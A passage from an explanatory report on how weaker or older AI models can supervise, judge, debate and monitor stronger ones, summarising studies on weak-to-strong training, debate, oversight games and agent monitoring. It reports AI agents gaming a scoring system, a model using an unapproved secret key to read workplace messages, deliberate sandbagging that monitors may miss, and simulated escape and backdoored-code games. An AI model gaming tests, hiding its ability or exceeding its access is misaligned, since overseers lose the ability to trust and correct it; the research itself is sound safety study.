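Several of their results support this. Larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Another test used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original large model and 78% after that model had trained on the weak labels, not far below the 82% that the model itself reached when trained fully on correct labels. So training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to find in the model's activations.

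### Where it worked and where it failed

The results were best on 22 standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

Burns and colleagues raised the PGR further by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped most when the gap between teacher and student was large, and slightly hurt smaller students. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several modifications of the training method, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

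On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when the gap between teacher and student was small. Training in steps, with each model labelling examples for a somewhat larger one, improved the chess results. This method made little difference on the language tasks and none on the third task, reward modelling.

A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to what a judge does, and it gave the worst results. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Training the student first on the conversation text, without the preference labels, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

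The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which someone supervising a superhuman model would not have.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's. Second, the students' training text already contained human-level answers to many of the tasks. Abilities beyond the human level would appear less directly in training text and might be harder to bring out. As a partial check on the second point, the team used AlexNet, an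 image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a newer vision model that had never seen any labels. The newer model still clearly outperformed AlexNet.

### Why the two experiments do not contradict each other

The shelf-life experiment tested whether a judge's skill carries over to unfamiliar answers. Every label was correct, because the problems had known answers, but the judge trained on older answers and was then tested on a different kind. The OpenAI experiment tested whether bad labels can bring out knowledge that a strong model already has. Its labels were faulty, but the test examples for the language tasks came from the same datasets as the training examples.

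The models being trained were different too. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B were among the weak generators, so they had little hidden knowledge of olympiad mathematics for training to bring out. This is only part of the explanation, because Mistral Small was one of the strong generators and still gained 1.1 to 5.9 points from training on newer answers. Being good at a subject evidently doesn't make a judge familiar with the kinds of mistakes newer models make.

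The results of the two experiments are also closer than the headlines suggest. In both, training with older or weaker material gave part of the benefit of training with better material. That share was usually over three-quarters for the trained judges, and ranged from almost none to almost all for the students.

This suggests that a developer training a judge for a new model should start from the strongest model available and include the new model's own answers in the training examples. An older model could supply some of the labels, preferably for a task where someone has checked that its mistakes don't carry over to the judge. The poor results on reward modelling are a reason not to assume that they won't. Even a judge that far surpasses the older model may be no more accurate than the new model, in which case the factor-two limit on the value of its verdicts still applies.

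### Bringing out abilities without any teacher

If the teacher's labels only indicate what the student already knows, it might be possible to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that trains a model on labels it has produced itself. (*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or training.)

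The method, *internal coherence maximisation*, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. It then picks another example and asks the model which label is most likely given all the others. If two labels contradict each other, for example by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, it changes them to the consistent combination that fits best. It keeps a new label if the whole set becomes more coherent, and occasionally keeps one that makes the set slightly less coherent, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The model then trains on the final labels.

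The score that the search tries to maximise is:

U = α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

| Task | Trained on own labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking school mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
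| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

The reference labels are correct answers in every row except the third, where they are ordinary human preferences. On the blog posts, five human annotators scored about 60%, so people could not have supplied good labels for that task. All the models in the table are versions of Llama, and they generally learned more from their own labels than from GPT-4o's. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also made labels that were exactly as accurate as the model's own but had random errors. Training on these gave worse results, so the number of mistakes is apparently not all that matters.

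These results also show how much an ordinary test can miss. On the first three tasks, the same Llama models often did no better than chance when the researchers only asked for an answer, even with a carefully tuned prompt. An evaluator who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do the tasks, since they succeeded after a little training that used no outside information.

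The team also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average, it matched a version trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus produced the scores, so this comparison depends on another AI judge from the same family.

The method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, the team built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The model had no way to know about this preference, and it did no better than guessing.

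### When another idea is more prominent than the truth

Training can fail less obviously on real tasks than on the poems, because a model may settle on the wrong idea and apply it consistently. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for this problem. Some used no labels, and others trained on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the skill would carry over to harder tasks. The researchers did not run internal coherence maximisation, but they included a method that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate.

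In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, to a mathematics problem. This lowered accuracy because some methods detected the character's agreement instead of whether the solution was correct. In another test, the task was to classify politicians' statements by whether they were factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

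A second difficulty was lopsided training data. An evaluator looking for malicious commands, for instance, will have mostly harmless examples, and can't know the exact proportion without labels. The third was questions with no definite answer. A good method should assign high confidence to answers in mathematics and low confidence to contested political claims, but the methods often failed to distinguish the two.

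No method reliably did well on any of the three difficulties, and combining methods only partly helped. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better. But all three difficulties are likely to come up when a developer wants to bring out a new model's knowledge on a question no one can check.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on weak labels can bring out the student's relevant knowledge while preserving what it knows about other tasks. The teacher's errors still partly determine how closely the student can match the target. Another theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise concludes that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student should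 not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

Other researchers have changed how the stronger model uses the weaker model's labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the stronger model selects when to use them. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues report in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* that much weaker models can substantially improve a stronger model's reasoning, not just its labelling.

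### AI agents take on the problem

The largest recent gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion, so the teacher was from an older generation as well as smaller. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

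Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Many of their methods compared the teacher's labels with signals from the student. One method estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different types of examples, and gave more weight to the student's own initial preference where the teacher seemed unreliable.

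The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. Some also cheated. One found correct labels by changing a single prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both teacher and student unnecessary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, says that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

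Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are therefore more informative. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding, because it relied heavily on the student's initial answers, which were poor there.

The team then turned to Claude Sonnet 4 and, using Anthropic's production systems, tried the method that estimates the teacher's errors. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think this may be because they did not elicit the preferences well, since they asked only for a one-word choice and did not let the model reason first. As of the end of 2026, the near-perfect result has been shown for only one pair of small models, and nobody has shown that it transfers to a frontier model.

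### Models that underperform on purpose

The students in these experiments did badly at first because nobody had yet brought out what they knew. A model might also do badly on purpose, for instance to appear less dangerous in a test before release. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. Training on a weaker model's labels is an attractive remedy because it doesn't require the evaluator to have correct answers or the model to cooperate.

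Suppose a new model could get 90% of yes/no questions right but deliberately gets 50%, and an older model gets 70%. Training on the older model's labels should move the new model away from 50%, since it would disagree with too many of them. But the new model could match every label by copying the older model's mistakes too, which would leave it at 70%. If it answered as well as it could, it would match at most 80% of the labels and score worse in training. The training therefore pushes the new model only towards the older model's accuracy. Any improvement beyond that depends on the right answers being easier to learn than the older model's mistakes.

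Burns and colleagues' larger students did find them easier, but those models had no reason to hide anything. A sandbagging model might be able to predict its teacher's mistakes and copy them on purpose, or underperform only when it recognises that it is being tested. The experiments described here did not include such a model, so their PGR scores do not show how well weak labels would work against one.

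The evaluator would also struggle to tell whether the remedy had worked. Calculating PGR requires correct labels and the score the model reaches when trained on them. If some correct labels are available, training on those directly is the better test, because a model that copies them gives the right answers. On tasks that only the new model can answer correctly, a score of 70% could mean that the training had failed or that 70% was the best the model could do.

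## Weaker overseers in games and debates against stronger models

The experiments so far tested how well a weaker model marks or teaches a stronger one that isn't working against it, but an overseer may also face a model that is trying to evade its oversight. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let weaker people or models supervise stronger ones reliably. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the weaker side's chances of success fall as the gap in ability grows.

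"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models in four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. It estimates that an overseer facing a model rated 400 points higher would succeed 9% to 14% of the time in three of the games. In the fourth, a debate, the overseer would succeed 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that guessed.

### What a 400-point gap means

The points come from the Elo system, best known from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning:

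overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's chance is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. With an 800-point gap, the chance is 1 in 101.

Engels and colleagues used a model's *general Elo* as a rough measure of its overall ability. This rating came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each game, the researchers also gave the model one rating as overseer and another as opponent. They paired every overseer with every opponent and chose the ratings that best fitted the results.

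The 400-point gap in the estimates is in general Elo. It is nearly twice the 225-point gap between Google's first Gemini Pro, from late 2023, which had a general rating of 1131, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, which had 1356.

### Why skill at a game has two plateaus

A lead in general ability can be worth a lot in one game and nothing in another. Most toddlers lose every game of chess, however bright they are for their age. Two adults who know how to play noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one of them is a genius. Engels and colleagues therefore describe skill at a game as a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end:

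- below a minimum level of general ability, g₁, skill stays at its lowest level
- between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, each extra general point adds α points of skill
- above g₂, skill stays at its highest level

The researchers tested this on a game in which two players take turns counting to 21, saying one to four numbers per turn. Whoever says 21 wins, and the first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy.

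The upper plateau helps an overseer whose best play is enough to win. For example, a smarter opponent gains no advantage over a computer that checks a pair of prime factors by multiplying them correctly.

### How the overseers did in four games

In the party game *Mafia*, one of six players is secretly the Mafia and eliminates a villager each night. The other five are the villagers, who act as overseers and try to identify the Mafia. More capable models played both roles better, but villager play improved more steeply with capability.

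In *Debate*, two copies of one model argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which answer is right. More capable judges chose correctly more often, but more capable debaters did not mislead the judge more often, presumably because the side arguing for the truth improved too. Results were similar on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, the capability of the judge or the debaters made little difference.

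In *Backdoor Code*, the opponent adds a hidden fault to a working program and the overseer has to say whether there is one. Here the opponent gained much more from general ability, but only because more capable models were more likely to produce faults that worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of less capable models.

In *Wargames*, a third model narrates a story about a fictional AI company. The opponent plays an AI that tries to escape, and the overseer plays the system guarding it. After five rounds, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. More capable overseers did better, while the opponent's ability made little difference.

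| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but it is less than two points above guessing. In the other three games, a player acting at random almost never wins. The low success rate in Wargames mostly shows that the game is hard for the overseer whatever the gap in ability, since the opponent's ability hardly matters.

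All four estimates depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the data. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest observed gap was 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate therefore describes a situation much worse for the overseer than any in the experiment.

### Crossing the gap in steps

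A developer could try to bridge a wide capability gap with *nested oversight*. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 64% of the time.

Whether extra steps help depends mainly on how much the game favours the overseer. Let *a* be the number of points by which an overseer outrates an opponent of the same general ability. In the simplest case, a point of general ability is worth one point of skill to either side. The chance of crossing a gap of *D* points in *n* equal steps is then:

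chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a) / 400))]^n

For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives:

| Overseer's advantage (a) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 points | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| 500 points | 50.0% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 62.1% |

Without an advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, so adding steps only adds chances to fail. If the overseer has an advantage, smaller steps replace one contest it would almost certainly lose with several it can win, though adding steps helps only up to a point. Engels and colleagues prove that, as the advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10) / 400, or about one for every 174 points.

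They then applied the same reasoning to the lines fitted to the four games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increased as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range, and one step was best for wider gaps, where the opponent had the advantage because it had improved faster. The success rates in the earlier table already assume the best number of steps, so nesting can't raise them. They fall further as the gap grows, except in Debate, where the rate settles near 50%.

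The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model is fit to oversee the next one once its own overseer has won. In practice, a flaw missed at one step could weaken every later one. The chain also needs models of intermediate ability, which a developer may not have after a large jump.

Repeating the process adds to the risk. If the whole chain failed only 1% of the time, the chance of 69 runs without a failure would be just under half. Engels and colleagues compare this kind of figure with the safety standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors, which require far higher success rates than any in their games.

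### Why two strong debaters might help a weak judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They suggested that a judge who cannot check a whole answer may still be able to check the one part that two experts disagree about.

Suppose two accountants give different totals for a list of 1,024 payments, and the judge has time to look up only one payment. Each accountant states a total for the first half of the list and for the second half. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they split that half the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single payment, which the judge looks up. This lets the judge catch a false total without adding anything, as long as the other accountant adds correctly.

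Most questions don't divide this neatly. For those, the proposal relies on a broader hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. If that is true, training models to win debates should also train them to be honest. Most experiments have skipped this training and prompted existing models to debate.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, and with direct answering, in which the judge works alone.

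Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared all three on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lower ability judged. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy across all nine sets, but consultancy was easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

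Debate had mixed results compared with the judge answering alone. It generally helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, although giving the judge the article worked better. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with debate than when they answered directly.

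The result was more encouraging when the stronger model could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judges about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and a little worse at accepting right ones.

### One critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models with a simpler format. A strong model proposes an answer. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether the answer is right and why. The proposer and critic then exchange arguments, and a weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct. The critic is free to agree, so neither side has to defend a position it would reject. The main baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

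The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers could tell whether each verdict was correct.

They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which, like balanced agreement, doesn't flatter a judge that approves everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is:

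F1 = 2 × true hits / (2 × true hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 61% of answers are right, a judge that approves every answer has 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 38 out of 100.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
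| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake.

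The first row is closest to this report's subject because an older model judges its direct successor. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answers from Opus 4.6, it rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its approval of correct answers by 33.3 points and of wrong ones by 8.5 points. According to Elasky and colleagues, the statement corrected the judge's tendency to disagree with a strong model on problems that the judge could not solve itself.

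Later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw only the critic's opening or the full exchange. Extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain, because giving the larger Qwen pair a second consultant instead of a critic raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

#### When the critic helps

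Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge carried out its own check in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. This explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because it is based on only five pairings.

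Part of the gain also depended on how badly the judge did without debate. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B one raised the score under consultancy from 69.2 to 80.5 but barely changed the score under debate, which went from 83.3 to 83.7. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also cut the advantage to 7.3 points, which the researchers regard as the more reliable estimate for that pair.

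A follow-up post by the same team, *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added three pairings on mathematics and found that debate helped in five of the eight pairings. After a commenter pointed out that macro-F1 can favour debate just because its verdicts are more evenly split between approval and rejection, the team published plain accuracy figures. By that measure, debate's advantage was about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 on programming for the larger Qwen pair, and between 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics for the two pairs that benefited.

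The mathematics results also show why the choice of baseline matters. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 under debate and 68.2 under consultancy, but 75.0 when it saw only the answer. The critic had only undone the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence. The weakest Qwen judge scored 5 points lower under debate than when it saw only the answer.

### Does the judge follow the truth or the better talker?

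A more serious reason for doubt, from the same post, is that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 47% when the critic was wrong, compared with 88% when the critic was right. Some of that drop is because the questions a good critic gets wrong are harder. But the researchers conclude that the judge is probably "rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, even though it was told to check both sides.

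If so, the developer is trusting the critic, the model it wanted to oversee. This did no harm in the experiment because nothing rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. The commenter objected that the format was closer to a grader with an assistant than to a debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about obscure scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

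Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone consultant did not help. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%. These gains are real, but they started from below the 50% that guessing would have scored.

AI judges without a planted belief started much higher, and reading the debate affected them unpredictably. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

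Debate did little to correct false beliefs planted in the judges. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with such a belief chose the right claim 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges improved the most, from 4% to 20%. The judges held these beliefs because their prompts told them to, so the test is only a rough guide to how a model with outdated knowledge would behave. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on debate to correct an old judge's outdated beliefs.

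### What happens when models train on debates

Training worsens the persuasion problem, because each debater gets thousands of chances to learn what persuades a particular judge. Still, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a mildly encouraging early result. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, with no comparable gain from training consultants.

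*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, using verdicts from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. They chose the pair to imitate a developer that uses its previous model to train the next one. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model in training soon overtook it.

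When the judge worked alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic trained alongside the model, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge alone. Delaying the decline matters more than the small two-point gain, because here too one would need the true answers to know when to stop training.

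Rebuttals also helped in this setting. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, letting the proposer answer the critic brought the model's accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. This is consistent with the findings of Elasky and colleagues, who measured single verdicts and did not address how rebuttals affect training.

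The benefit depended on strict length limits of up to 150 words on the critic's statements. Without them, the critic won almost every exchange, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. With the limits, however, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error.

Another team saw the critic win this way in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games* (2026), which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems under a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model's answers improved throughout, and by more than under consultancy. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse because the critic learned to condemn every answer and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. These results come from one training run per method.

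Proposers can apparently improve even under a judge that the critic has corrupted. A corrupted judge may therefore be acceptable if the developer only wants better answers, but it is a problem if the developer also needs the judge's verdicts, for instance to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

### How far the games resemble real oversight

Engels and colleagues had the models in the four oversight games play roles, telling them to deceive or escape. The researchers acknowledge that planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, whereas a real attack might be spread across several files. The debate experiments mostly used questions with known answers, where a developer needs debate least.

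Researchers in this field reply that they need known answers to test whether a method works at all, and that their main contribution is a way of measuring it. Engels and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis in more realistic settings, such as model training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have since tested debate in training, though still on mathematics. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier developer has been documented using scalable oversight protocols like these in production.

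Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The Chatbot Arena ratings also reflect what people like to read, which isn't the same as ability. Anyone can update the curves by adding newer models, and the general finding that overseers do worse as the gap widens will probably hold.

The exact numbers may not generalize, and the shape of the curves is a reason for caution. On the lower plateau, models of very different ability perform equally badly at a task. If today's models are on that plateau for some form of deception, tests will show no improvement from one generation to the next until a model passes the threshold, and a line fitted to the earlier models would not predict the improvement.

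## Older models as monitors and auditors of newer agents

The oversight games only simulated escape from an overseer. Developers now also use AI overseers on real *agents*, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined how well this works and how long it is likely to last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, and concluded that oversight mostly works today but relies on features of current models that later ones may not have.

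### Auditing, monitoring and investigation

The report divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during training and use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

Auditors assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, but it may not if it recognises the test. Monitoring relies heavily on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that current models write out in text as they work. Investigators need records to reconstruct what an agent did. Today's agents store notes and message each other in text, but future ones might store memories as strings of numbers. They might also keep updating their weights (the internal numbers that determine a model's behaviour) between sessions, so an investigator could be examining a model that had changed since the incident.

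Taylor and colleagues describe more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and rate them for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. The ratings are judgements and don't cover systems far beyond human ability.

In a personal comment on the report, Taylor calls current oversight "pretty decent" and thinks developers can usually catch a model that deliberately misbehaves. Flaws the model is unaware of, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, are usually much harder to find.

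### What a monitor sees

An agent reads its task, then writes reasoning, runs a command and reads the result, repeating these steps until it has finished. A monitor receives some or all of the record of this work, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's monitor gives a severity score from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 means the behaviour appears to be part of a broader plan. People can then review the serious cases.

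OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, compares monitors that see different parts of the record:

- A reasoning-only monitor sees the task and the chain of thought.
- An action-only monitor sees the task, the commands, their results and the final answer.
- A full-record monitor sees all of these.

The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so this is a direct test of an older model watching a newer one. It answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer, and OpenAI compared its verdicts with ground truth. The score was the square of a geometric mean:

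score = share of true cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 90% of the true cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those given only the actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. But monitors given only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, and those given the full record generally scored lower as well. Monitors given only the actions scored higher on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that rise to imperfections in the tests.

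OpenAI attributes most of the drop in the reasoning-only score to Astra's shorter and sometimes empty chains of thought. The monitor's age could also have contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol read both its own kind of reasoning and a newer model's, and its own may have been easier for it to follow.

### Why a weaker monitor may be enough

Noticing that an agent has broken a rule can take much less skill than doing the agent's work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks, with Astra writing the last turn in place of the original model and another model simulating its tools' responses. In one task, the user asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the secret key in the service's settings and used it to read workplace messages as if it were the service. A monitor can flag this without being able to fix the notifications, because it only has to recognize that the user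 asked for debugging and that nobody had approved using the key.

More harmful actions tend to be easier for a monitor to catch. In another test, OpenAI placed a vulnerable server outside the scope of a hacking exercise and told Astra to attack it. The full-record monitor caught every successful attack.

A monitor can also have information that the agent lacks. To find out whether Astra was reacting to being tested, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model older than GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's reasoning. OpenAI told this monitor what the test was for and which server was the trap. A monitor can also make mistakes because it lacks context. In a test of whether models ask before acting, the reasoning-only monitor sometimes disagreed with the ground truth because it could not see the later message in which the user gave approval.

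*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that agents can be easier to audit than human employees because agents leave extensive logs and a company can subject them to constant monitoring that people would not accept.

The experts in the AISI report disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, is enough to prevent harm. If so, a developer could manage without readable reasoning. Otherwise, the developer needs stronger evidence before release that the model itself is trustworthy. Taylor and colleagues consider action monitoring necessary but not sufficient.

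### When a weaker monitor is not enough

A monitor may be unable to follow an agent's work well enough to detect whether the agent is holding back. Suppose an agent doing safety research submits a poor experiment. The monitor can recognize that the experiment is poor, but to determine whether the agent held back, it would also have to estimate how well the agent could have done. An older model that can't do the research itself is poorly equipped to make that estimate.

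OpenAI tested this kind of sandbagging by telling Astra to underperform and hide it. The company concluded that its monitors would probably not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. The test measured what Astra can do when instructed, so it doesn't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag.

The amount of material is another problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review. An AI monitor can read everything, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions involve serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 92% of the sessions people have to review are harmless.

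Misbehaviour may also leave less written evidence as models improve. AISI tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. Its time horizon, the length of task in skilled human working time that it completes half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. (AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.)

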